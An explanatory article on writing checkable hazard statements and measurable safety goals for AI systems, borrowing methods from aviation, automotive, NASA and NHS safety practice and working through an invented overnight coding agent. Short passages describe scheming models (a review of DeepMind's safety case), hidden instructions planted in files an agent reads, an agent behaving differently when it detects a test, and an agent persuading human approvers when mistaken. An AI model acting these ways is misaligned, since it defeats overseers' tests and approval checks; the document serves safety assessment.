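# Hazard statements and measurable safety goals in AI deployment documents

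## What a hazard statement and a safety goal are

Companies that release AI systems usually publish documents that describe what could go wrong and what they undertake to prevent. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry wrote such documents long before AI developers adopted some of the same forms. A *model card* is a developer's published description of a model, and a *system card* also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. That limit is often a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A *hazard log* is a running list of hazards with their causes, effects, ratings, controls, owners and status. In a *safety case*, a developer argues step by step, from test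 results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in given operating conditions.

An outsider can check some statements in AI deployment documents but not others, such as "The model may produce harmful content," which is true of nearly every language model and would stay true whatever the developer did. Whether a statement can be checked depends mostly on which details the writer includes, and safety engineers have names for those details.

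### Harm, hazard, risk and goal

*Harm* is injury, death, loss of property or other damage to people, society or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In the machinery standard ISO 12100, for example, a hot surface is a hazard and a burn is the harm. The burn can happen only when a person is within reach of the surface, which the standard calls a hazardous situation. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this standard to robots controlled by a language model.

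*Risk* combines the likelihood and severity of a hazard's harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with a language model. The hazard is that the model's completions carry bias that hurts some groups more than others. She rates its severity as critical, since discrimination or incitement may injure several people, and its likelihood as occasional, which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A new filter that makes biased completions rarer lowers the risk without removing the hazard. The risk that remains after all the controls are in place is the *residual risk*. Khlaaf's hazard log template has separate columns for the ratings before and after mitigation.

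A *hazard statement* is a sentence or record that names the system, the conditions, the unsafe event and the harm it can cause. A *safety goal* is a top-level commitment to prevent or limit that hazard. It is measurable when it specifies a metric and a limit. Engineers use the goal to derive *safety requirements*, each a testable demand on one part of the system.

A safety requirement is easily confused with an ordinary description of what the product should do. Khlaaf gives an example of each for a self-driving car. The ordinary requirement is that the car shall move into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the ordinary requirement every time and still cut off a motorcyclist.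 Khlaaf therefore disagrees with researchers who treat "safe" as another word for "aligned with what people intended", because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers wanted.

The last basic term, *operating conditions*, means the users, tools, settings and environment that a safety claim covers. The vehicle industry calls this the *operational design domain*. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in the rain, so an honest claim covers only the conditions that were tested.

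### How AI papers mix the words up

AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as Khlaaf points out, though the words come from different fields. "Threat" is a security term for an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Security protects the system from such events, whereas safety protects people and their surroundings from harm the system causes. For example, an attacker hiding instructions in a file that an AI agent will read is a threat. If the agent wipes a customer database, a hazard log should list the deletion whether or not an attacker was involved, because the customers lose their records in both cases.

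Careful authors also define "hazard" differently. Khlaaf treats a hazard as a condition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, defines it as any "event or activity" with the potential to cause harm. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "risk source", which they say other international standards call a "hazard" for essentially the same concept. They add that their risk sources correspond to what other databases of AI dangers list as "risks", and they count inadequate safeguards as possible risk sources. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write as safety engineers correcting AI researchers' loose practices, but their two examples of a "hazardous event" are deceptive alignment and a model's capabilities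 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, neither of which is an event in the everyday sense.

Calling a hazard a "risk" is sometimes harmless, but it causes problems when a reader compares documents. A developer who lists forty "risks" may have listed forty hazards without giving the likelihood or severity of any of them. Nobody can then tell which to deal with first or whether a control has helped.

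### From a vague warning to a checkable statement

Suppose a company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, work unsupervised overnight with write access to company systems. The only warning in the developer's document is "The agent may take unintended actions."

No observation could contradict that sentence. It is true whether the agent works faultlessly for a year or destroys the order database on its first night. The table adds one element at a time, and every detail in it is invented.

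| Element | What the writer adds | What a checker can now do |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2 of the agent: language model, memory, tools and command filter | Obtain the same software, and tell whether a later release falls under the statement |
| Operating conditions | Runs overnight without supervision, with write access to the code repositories and the live order database | Rebuild the setting for a test, and notice a deployment outside it |
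| Unsafe event | Deletes or overwrites order records that its task did not cover | Read a log and decide, yes or no, whether the event happened |
| Harm | Up to 40,000 customers lose a day's orders; the company loses up to $2 million | Rank this hazard against others, and ask whether the controls match the stakes |
| Measure | Share of overnight tasks with at least one such event | Calculate the same figure from the same logs |
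| Limit | At most 1 task in 10,000 | Declare a pass or a failure |
| Confidence | 95 per cent | Reject a pass that rests on too few tasks |
| Evidence | Test report of 3 August 2026: 30,000 tasks on a copy of the company's systems, no such event | Open the report and repeat part of the test |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure, who can suspend the agent | Question a named person, and find out whether anyone acts on a breach |
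| End of validity | 31 January 2027, or any earlier change of model, tools or access rights | Tell whether the statement still applies today |

A hazard statement names the system, the conditions, the event and the harm. Adding a measure and a limit turns it into a measurable safety goal, such as "Release 4.2, running unattended, shall damage records outside its task in at most 1 task in 10,000." One resulting safety requirement is that the database shall refuse any delete command from the agent unless a person has approved it. The residual risk includes a tired engineer approving the wrong command.

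Some real documents leave these elements out, which makes their claims harder to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outside reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers admired much of the argument and called it unusually explicit for a public AI safety document. But they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it. The claim covered "internal deployment", with no detail on which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. That could have meant a few research groups or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The amount of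 evidence the argument needed depended on which was meant.

"Severe harm" had no definition in the argument either, so the reviewers supplied their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind left the term open because, as its researchers had written in other work, society and not the company should decide which harms are severe. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly argue that a safety team or its managers should not decide unilaterally what risk is acceptable. The reviewers answered that, without a consensus in society, the developer still has to make clear what scale of harm the argument covers. They seem right, because a company can write "this argument covers incidents with more than 100 deaths" without claiming that 99 deaths would be tolerable, and critics can then dispute the threshold.

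A safety claim can specify the conditions of use and still leave "safe" undefined. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. A checker can verify that the users are employees and the inputs are text, but not that the system is safe, because the claim doesn't specify an event, a harm or a limit.

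Writers can easily omit the measure because a number can look like one. Khlaaf's "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10" for biased completions does not specify a denominator, and the figure would mean very different things for completions, conversations and users. She presents the entry as an informal illustration and says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of her paper. She also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can estimate them well yet: the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't quantify its failures as they do for conventional control systems.

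*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way round this that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The developer sets a maximum failure probability, then tests the system and certifies before deployment that failures stay under that maximum for a stated domain of inputs, with no guarantee outside it. For the coding agent, 30,000 test tasks without a failure support the goal only if they resemble the tasks the company will set, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that test conditions always differ from real use to some degree. So a limit with a confidence level applies only to the test conditions, and someone has to argue separately that those conditions are close enough to real use.

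The end date matters because AI systems change quickly and often on purpose. The DeepMind argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities. Its reviewers noted that some of these, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them. They wanted the argument to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which a calendar date alone does not do.

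### The same contrast in published examples

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, built a tool that suggests risks to teams planning an AI product. Their instructions to its language model include a bad example, "Creates bias in the system", and a good one, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". The good example describes an event and indicates whom it hurts, so a tester could change only the names on a batch of resumes and compare the scores. But it sets no limit on the gap between scores, so the tester could not say whether the product had failed. For a companion chatbot, they told workshop teams that "mental health" was too vague for a developer to act on, but that sycophantic relationships with the companion were specific enough. Their experiment compared teams with and without AI help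 and did not isolate the effect of specific wording, so this advice is guidance rather than a finding.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a broad risk, such as a general-purpose AI system making things up, from a narrower one, such as the system inventing a polling station when a voter asks where to cast a ballot in a national election. An assessor can test for the narrower risk by asking where voters at a few hundred addresses should go and counting the false answers. The report concludes that "Better-specified risks are easier to assess and mitigate", but adds that the assessor must know how people use the system. In this example, the assessor has to realise that voters will ask it where to vote.

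Specific wording also has a drawback, because it can leave hazards out. A test for invented polling stations won't catch a wrong election date, and a general-purpose system has more uses than any developer can list. This is a fair reason to keep a broad category in the document with specific statements underneath it, but a weaker reason to publish only the category. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), which surveys earlier work on AI documentation, developers who read the risk sections of model documentation often find them ambiguous and not specific enough.

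### Completeness of form, coverage and evidence

A document has *completeness of form* when every field has an entry. It has *completeness of coverage* when it lists every relevant hazard, and *completeness of evidence* when every goal links to proof.

Form is the easiest to check, since a short program can find an empty cell. The example row in Khlaaf's template covers a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin. It has a risk rating, but the cells for mitigations and for the rating after mitigation are still empty. It is just as easy to fill cells with uninformative entries, such as "Owner: the safety team. Limit: as low as possible. Evidence: internal testing." Safety engineers call the result *paper safety*, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached.

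Coverage is harder because a document doesn't show which hazards it has missed. The record for the coding agent could be flawless even if the hazard log never mentions that the agent might copy passwords into a public repository. Khlaaf proposes going through the operating conditions category by category (application, users, points of attack, protected groups, assets) and asking what could go wrong at each combination. Gipiškis and colleagues offer their catalogue as a checklist for the same search but warn against assuming it is exhaustive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about its three headings (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) and adds that a risk may fall under several of them. A developer can therefore argue that its coverage is complete but cannot prove it.

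A log can also have good coverage but too little evidence. Suppose the company lists forty hazards for its agent, including passwords, but has test reports for only six. Or suppose the report for the database hazard covers 2,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000. At the same confidence, 2,000 tasks support a limit of only about 1 in 670, so the report doesn't show that the agent meets the goal, even though every field is filled in and the link works.

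The opposite failure is to give good evidence that covers too few hazards. It is probably harder to notice, because readers look at the evidence. DeepMind published its tests for scheming along with the argument. Its safety framework at the time covered misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The reviewers pointed out that this left out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming, and harm from plain mistakes. They could not tell whether DeepMind meant to exclude such cases from the argument. DeepMind had published no hazard analysis with the paper, so the reviewers drew up their own list of ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm. They concluded that mundane unreliability could do so without scheming.

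## How safety engineering writes hazards and goals that can be tested

DeepMind's reviewers had to list the hazards themselves before they could judge its safety argument. In older industries, engineers write that list first, using established methods to word each hazard, search for missing ones and turn the list into tests. They developed these methods for valves, brakes and flight software. Most of the steps also work on the coding agent from the previous section, and those that don't mostly fail when applied to the language model inside it.

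### NASA's four-part sentence

NASA (2023), in a risk management handbook that dates from 2011, asks anyone who reports a concern to write it as one sentence with four parts. The *condition* is a present fact that causes worry, and the *departure* is an undesired event that the condition makes more likely. The *asset* is whatever the event would damage. The *consequence* is the resulting failure to meet a requirement. With invented details, the sentence for the coding agent could run:

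> Given that the agent can write to the live order database and nobody watches it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (condition), there is a possibility of it deleting records outside its task (departure), adversely impacting the order database (asset), thereby leading to the loss of a day's orders from up to 40,000 customers (consequence).

NASA calls this a risk statement. Here it counts as a hazard statement because it doesn't include likelihood or severity, which analysts add in a later step.

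NASA's handbook gives reasons for choosing this format over a shorter one that goes straight from condition to consequence. Stating the departure separately makes the writer describe what has to happen before the harm does. Naming the asset separately makes it easier to see which part of the organisation is responsible. In the example, that is the team that runs the order database, which may not be the team that bought the agent. The condition has to be a fact that someone else can verify, so that the risk database doesn't fill up with speculation.

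Training slides from NASA's Safety and Mission Assurance Directorate (2024) use three parts, with an "intermediate consequence" in the middle and no separate asset. Their test for the condition is stricter: it must raise the likelihood of a failure, which the lack of a backup does not automatically do. For the agent, the unwatched hours are a stronger condition than write access alone, which would be weak because every database tool has it.

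Writers must also describe the consequence as if nobody had done anything to prevent it. "The agent may delete orders, but the nightly backup would restore them" breaks this rule, so a reader would not learn how much the company could lose if the backup failed. NASA concedes that the resulting statements can look artificial, because no project would ignore such a problem. Writers put ideas for fixing the problem in a free-form narrative underneath.

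A risk manager then checks the entry against eight questions, including whether objective evidence supports the condition and whether the harm affects at least one objectively measurable requirement. If an answer is "no" or "unknown", the manager returns the entry to its writer. The manager would return the vague warning from the previous section, "The agent may take unintended actions."

The handbook also shows how such a sentence leads to a measurable goal. In its fictional worked example, a probe carrying plutonium has to brake in the atmosphere of a distant planet that scientists know little about. It may meet unexpected conditions, break up and contaminate the planet. The mission's planners require that the probability of plutonium contamination not exceed 0.1 per cent. Analysts simulate four mission designs many times, with uncertain inputs, and compare each design's estimated probability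 with this limit. The example contains everything a safety goal needs, including a measure that someone can calculate before launch.

In the handbook's second version, NASA (2025) changed the sentence to end with the objective at stake, such as the company's promise to ship orders within two days. The consequence now describes only the state of the damaged asset. NASA also added a format for dangers that nobody can describe yet, which starts from a *leading indicator*, a measurement that has tended to correlate with unforeseen failures. In NASA's example, engineers record a risk if new requirements push a design's complexity past a "watch" level, even though they cannot name the event. A company could do the same with the number of tools its agent can call, but only after someone had shown that agents with more tools fail more often in unforeseen ways.

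### Hazards as states to forbid

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the losses people consider unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. Each hazard statement names the system, the unsafe condition and the numbered losses linked to it. Inverting the unsafe condition gives a constraint on the system, and the same method gives constraints on individual commands at the level below.

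| Step | What the analyst writes for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Losses | L-1: Customers lose their orders. L-2: Outsiders obtain customer data. |
| Hazard | H-1: The order system has no accurate record of an order that a customer has placed [L-1] |
| System constraint | SC-1: The order system must keep an accurate record of every order that a customer places [H-1] |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-1: The agent sends a delete command to the live database while its task covers only test data [H-1] |
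| Controller constraint | C-1: The agent must not send a delete command to the live database while its task covers only test data [UCA-1] |
| Loss scenario | The live database and the test copy have nearly the same name, and the agent mistakes one for the other |

In this scheme, the missing order is the hazard and the agent's deletion is a cause. Leveson and Thomas insist on this distinction because a list of component failures tends to leave out other causes of the same state. H-1 also covers an order that goes missing because an engineer restores the wrong backup. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around what its designers can control. A nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material to a city, so their hazard is the release of that material.

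After writing the constraint and before listing the unsafe commands, analysts draw a diagram of who controls whom. In the agent's diagram, command arrows run from the engineer to the agent and from the agent to the database, and feedback arrows run back up. Drawing the diagram may be enough to expose a fault. In this case, feedback from the database stops at the agent at night because no person is reading it.

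The analyst then considers four ways each command can cause a hazard: the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* warns against replacing the context with the outcome. "The agent sends a delete command resulting in lost orders" is an example of this mistake. Most delete commands are harmless, and the entry doesn't specify when one is wrong.

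The handbook also bars the words "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental" from hazard statements. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", for example, only repeats that the hazard is hazardous. The handbook recommends stating the condition instead, such as an aircraft being too close to another. A list should start with no more than about seven to ten hazards, because people struggle to notice what is missing from a long one. Analysts can split each hazard into narrower ones later.

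STPA considers the worst case and sets likelihood aside. An analyst must keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The method produces a thorough list but no numerical limits. Many of the handbook's own constraints for an aircraft's brakes contain "TBD" (to be determined) where the number of seconds should go. A team that wants to say how often the agent may break C-1 has to find that number some other way. The method seems to suit AI well enough, since Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations for three AI systems.

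### Guide words for missing hazards

People can only describe the hazards they have thought of. In the 1960s, engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) to find overlooked hazards in chemical plants. A team takes one part of the plant at a time, states what the designers intend it to do, and combines that intention with each *guide word* on a fixed list. For a pipe, the team might combine the guide word "more" with "flow" and ask what could raise the flow, what would happen next, and whether anything would warn the operators.

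Suppose the coding agent's task is to copy last month's completed orders to an archive and then delete them from the live database. The guide words suggest these departures from the intention:

| Guide word | Possible departure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent deletes the orders without copying them | The company loses a month of records |
| More | It also deletes this month's orders | Customers' open orders disappear |
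| Part of | It copies the orders but not the linked payments | Staff cannot process refunds |
| As well as | It does the task and copies the database password into a public code repository | Outsiders can read customer data |
| Reverse | It copies the archive over the live database | The warehouse ships old orders again |
| Other than | It runs the task on the payroll database | Employees go unpaid |
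| Early | It deletes the orders before the copy is complete | Some orders exist nowhere |

The guide word "as well as" reveals the password hazard that was missing from the otherwise flawless log in the previous section. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require people to be especially imaginative. NASA, which lists HAZOP among the techniques that the process industries have used for decades, gets a similar effect by sorting risks into categories and looking for empty ones. In NASA's planetary probe example, the team notices that it has recorded nothing under staffing, and a member then thinks of a shortage of programmers who know the mission's old software.

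HAZOP needs a stated intention, though, and a general-purpose agent may receive a different task every night. A company can study typical tasks or commands, but not every request in advance. Leveson and Thomas raise a deeper objection to methods that look for deviations: the intention itself may be wrong. A working aircraft under full control can still fly into a mountain. Similarly, an engineer might ask the agent to delete "inactive" customers, using a definition that includes people who are waiting for a delivery. The agent would do exactly as asked, so an analyst using guide words would find no deviation.

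### From a rating to a safe state

Car engineers need to decide how much effort to devote to each hazard. ISO 26262 (2011, second edition 2018) is the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it start from a *hazardous event*, a hazard in a particular driving situation. Power steering that turns the wheel by itself is a hazard, and the same fault on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour is a hazardous event.

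They rate each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 can mean a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers or other road users could avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). When no rating is zero, adding the three digits gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For any lower sum, the company's ordinary quality management is enough. The steering fault on the motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D.

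The team then writes a safety goal, for example that the steering system shall not apply torque that the driver has not requested. The goal inherits level D. Where possible, it also has a *safe state*, such as a switched-off motor that leaves the driver to steer by hand, and a time limit. The limit depends on how long the fault can last before it causes the hazardous event. If that were 20 milliseconds, the electronics would have to detect the fault and switch off the motor within that time.

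Level D allows random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, to violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of the parts and how the design connects them, rather than measuring it in operation. The target does not cover software errors. Software does not wear out, so the standard sets no failure rate for it and instead requires stricter methods of design and testing at higher levels. An AI model's mistakes belong with software errors, so it would be wrong to quote 10⁻⁸ as a failure rate that carmakers already guarantee and that a model should match.

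The coding agent only partly fits this scheme. ISO 26262 rates severity by injuries to people, so 40,000 lost orders would score S0 and get no integrity level. The company would need its own severity scale for money and data. Exposure is highest because the agent works every night, and controllability is lowest because nobody is awake to intervene.

Adding an alarm and an on-call engineer may not improve the controllability rating much, because a delete command can finish in under a second and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. needs several minutes to respond. The safeguard has to act before the command runs, which is a good reason for the requirement that the database itself refuse unapproved deletions. The alarm is still useful for recovery. If the warehouse starts packing at 6 a.m. and restoring the database takes two hours, the company has until 4 a.m. to notice the loss.

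The safe state may have to include undoing an unfinished task as well as cutting off the agent's access. For example, an agent that loses access halfway through moving records may leave some of them in neither place.

### Tracing every line in both directions

Aviation engineers look for gaps by comparing documents with software line by line. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, replaced DO-178B (1992) in 2011. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the standard's strictest level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, requires engineers to link system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code.

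Every requirement must be linked to code and to a test, so a requirement without a test is easy to spot. Every piece of code must also be linked to a requirement. Code without one counts as a fault in certification even if it works perfectly, because nobody has said what it is for or checked what else it does. Engineers also record which parts of the code run during the tests. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the aircraft may not need the code.

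The coding agent's command filter is ordinary software, so a team could trace between its requirements, code and tests. The requirement is that the database refuse unapproved deletions, and the test sends it a few hundred of them. Working backward from the code, the team might find a branch in the filter that lets through any command from a maintenance account, which no requirement covers. The team would then have to remove the branch or write a requirement and a test for it. Either change would close a hole that the test of ordinary deletions would have missed.

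Tracing finds gaps between layers, but it cannot find a hazard left out of the top layer, because the requirement, code and test for that hazard are missing too, and the remaining links look complete. A test report alone is also not enough. According to Zietsman, evidence under the standard has to support the particular objective it is cited for and hold up under review by someone who did not produce it.

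The chain from requirement to implementation breaks at the language model inside the agent, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. No group of those numbers implements "do not delete orders", so an engineer can't trace that requirement forward to a part of the model, or trace a group of numbers back to a requirement. Excess behaviour therefore leaves no trace like the one the maintenance branch left. Zietsman quotes a study for European aviation regulators which concluded that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

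He adds that many models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different actions on different nights. Randomness is probably the smaller problem, because a developer can remove most of it by fixing the model's settings, but the model would still have no readable design behind its behaviour. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes the same gap more generally. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system behaves deterministically and that its behaviour is safe in every function. The guidance says that developers will need other kinds of argument, for which there were no agreed norms at the time, but it does not rule out AI in safety-related systems.

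Zietsman would keep the discipline for the documents that govern an agent, such as its standing instructions. These are fixed texts, so a reviewer can ask which check belongs to each rule and when the text expires. For expiry he borrows from DO-330, a companion standard for the software tools that aviation engineers use. If a tool's surroundings change, the company must show that the old approval still applies, or the approval lapses. The coding agent's approval would lapse in the same way when the company moved to a new database. This is a sensible rule for paperwork, though Zietsman is also promoting a checklist of his own. Linking each rule to a check doesn't show that the agent follows the rule, so the company still has to measure how often the agent breaks it.

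### How many clean trials a limit needs

The goal for the coding agent was at most 1 damaging task in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of tests this takes follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent fails on each task with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of *n* tasks without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

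*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs *n* ≈ 30,000 tasks with no failures. If failures do occur, the tester instead finds the value of *p* at which that many failures or fewer would happen 5 per cent of the time.

| Failures in *n* tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 30,000 |
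| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 77,500 |

The tester should choose the number of tasks beforehand. If the tester plans 30,000 tasks but, after one failure, carries on to 47,400 and claims the result in the second row, an agent exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Fixing the fault behind the failure causes a bigger problem, because the earlier tasks then tested a different release and, strictly, the count goes back to zero.

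The test can also fail agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, would complete 30,000 tasks without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing must either build an agent much safer than the limit or run many more trials. This is one legitimate reason to hesitate before publishing a strict number.

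All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials are not independent when a tester makes 30,000 tasks from 300 templates with 100 small variations each. If the agent always handles all the variations of a template alike, the tester has effectively run 300 trials, which support a limit of only 1 in 100. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 300 and 30,000. A common correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, 30,000 tasks count as about 2,750 independent trials, which support a limit of roughly 1 in 900. A run with no failures gives the tester no way to estimate *r*, so someone has to argue for its value.

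A test set may leave out rare but dangerous tasks. Suppose one real task in a hundred involves moving the database, and the agent damages records in one of every twenty such moves. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. If the test set contains no moves, the agent may pass all 30,000 tests, and another million such tests would not reveal these failures. An agent that can tell the test copy from the live database may also behave differently in each.

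The log also has to record the failures. If it shows the damage in only four out of five damaging tasks, the tester needs 37,500 tasks with no logged damage to support the same limit.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the US research institute RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving fleet was no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Less severe events are far easier to test for. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to make the same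 claim about injuries.

They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that companies needed other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. This argument concerns rare events and does not rule out numerical limits in general. A software agent can run 30,000 tasks in parallel on copies of a database, perhaps within days, but testing a limit of 1 in 100 million would require 300 million tasks.

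For rarer failures, a developer can divide the problem into parts, as hardware engineers do. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in at most 1 task in 100, and the database gate lets through at most 1 such attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that each limit holds at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the developer needs about 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test the combined rate directly, although the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90 per cent. This method works only if the failures are independent. If a person has to approve deletions and the agent is most persuasive when it is most mistaken, the gate will fail on the attempts it is meant to stop. A tester therefore has to try the gate on the agent's own mistakes as well as on deletions invented by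 engineers.

### A signed log with open hazards

Correct formats and calculations do little good if nobody reads the result. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot-air duct.

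The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had already drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this sort. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards in its analysis "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. At a handover meeting in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and he found that it deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained. The ministry's team accepted the work. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the decision without reading BAE Systems' reports.

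An open entry in a hazard log is not a fault in itself. NASA expects some risks to start above the acceptable level and plans how far each should fall by each project milestone, so reviewers can compare the plan with the result. The Nimrod team, however, treated the log as finished when much of it still listed work to be done.

Haddon-Cave attributed this largely to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. Like a run of trials without failures, long service is evidence of safety only under the conditions in which it took place. The Nimrod gained its in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s, well after it entered service. Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

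## Hazard logs and safety goals in clinical AI and automated vehicles

Health services in England keep hazard logs for clinical software, including AI, and companies that run driverless cars build safety cases for them. In both fields the maker can state the product's purpose in a sentence, so its hazards are easier to list than those of a general-purpose model. To set limits, health services mostly rate risk in words in their hazard logs, while car companies can count crashes and compare them with those of human drivers.

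### What DCB0129 and DCB0160 require

Two standards cover clinical software in England's National Health Service (NHS). DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital or surgery. Both date from 2009, with current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

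The manufacturer writes a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with training in digital safety, oversees the work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the manufacturer can use the same report for every customer, but each customer, such as a hospital, must also assess the product in its own circumstances. A tool that transcribes well in a quiet consulting room may make errors when transcribing a paramedic at the roadside.

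According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a safety case of this kind usually has to show that people have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. Following a technical standard is not enough to show this.

The NHS hazard log template has columns for each hazard's description, possible causes, potential clinical impact, existing controls and initial risk. Further columns cover additional controls, residual risk, the owner of any outstanding action and the hazard's status. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, also calls for version numbers or timestamps, so readers can see when an entry changed. The template covers most of what a hazard statement needs, but it has no column for a measured failure rate, a confidence level or an expiry date.

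Safety officers rate each risk by combining its severity with its likelihood. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* reproduces the scales, which define every category in words. Severity depends on the injury and the number of patients, so the death of several patients is "catastrophic" and a single death is "major". A matrix in the DCB0129 guidance then gives a rating from 1 to 5. For a hazard that could kill one patient, it works like this:

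| Likelihood | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 5 | Unacceptable |
| High: reasonably expected in most cases | 4 | The organisation must remove the hazard or add controls |
| Medium: possible | 3 | Undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical |
| Low: will not occur in the great majority of occasions | 3 | As for medium |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 2 | Acceptable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth |

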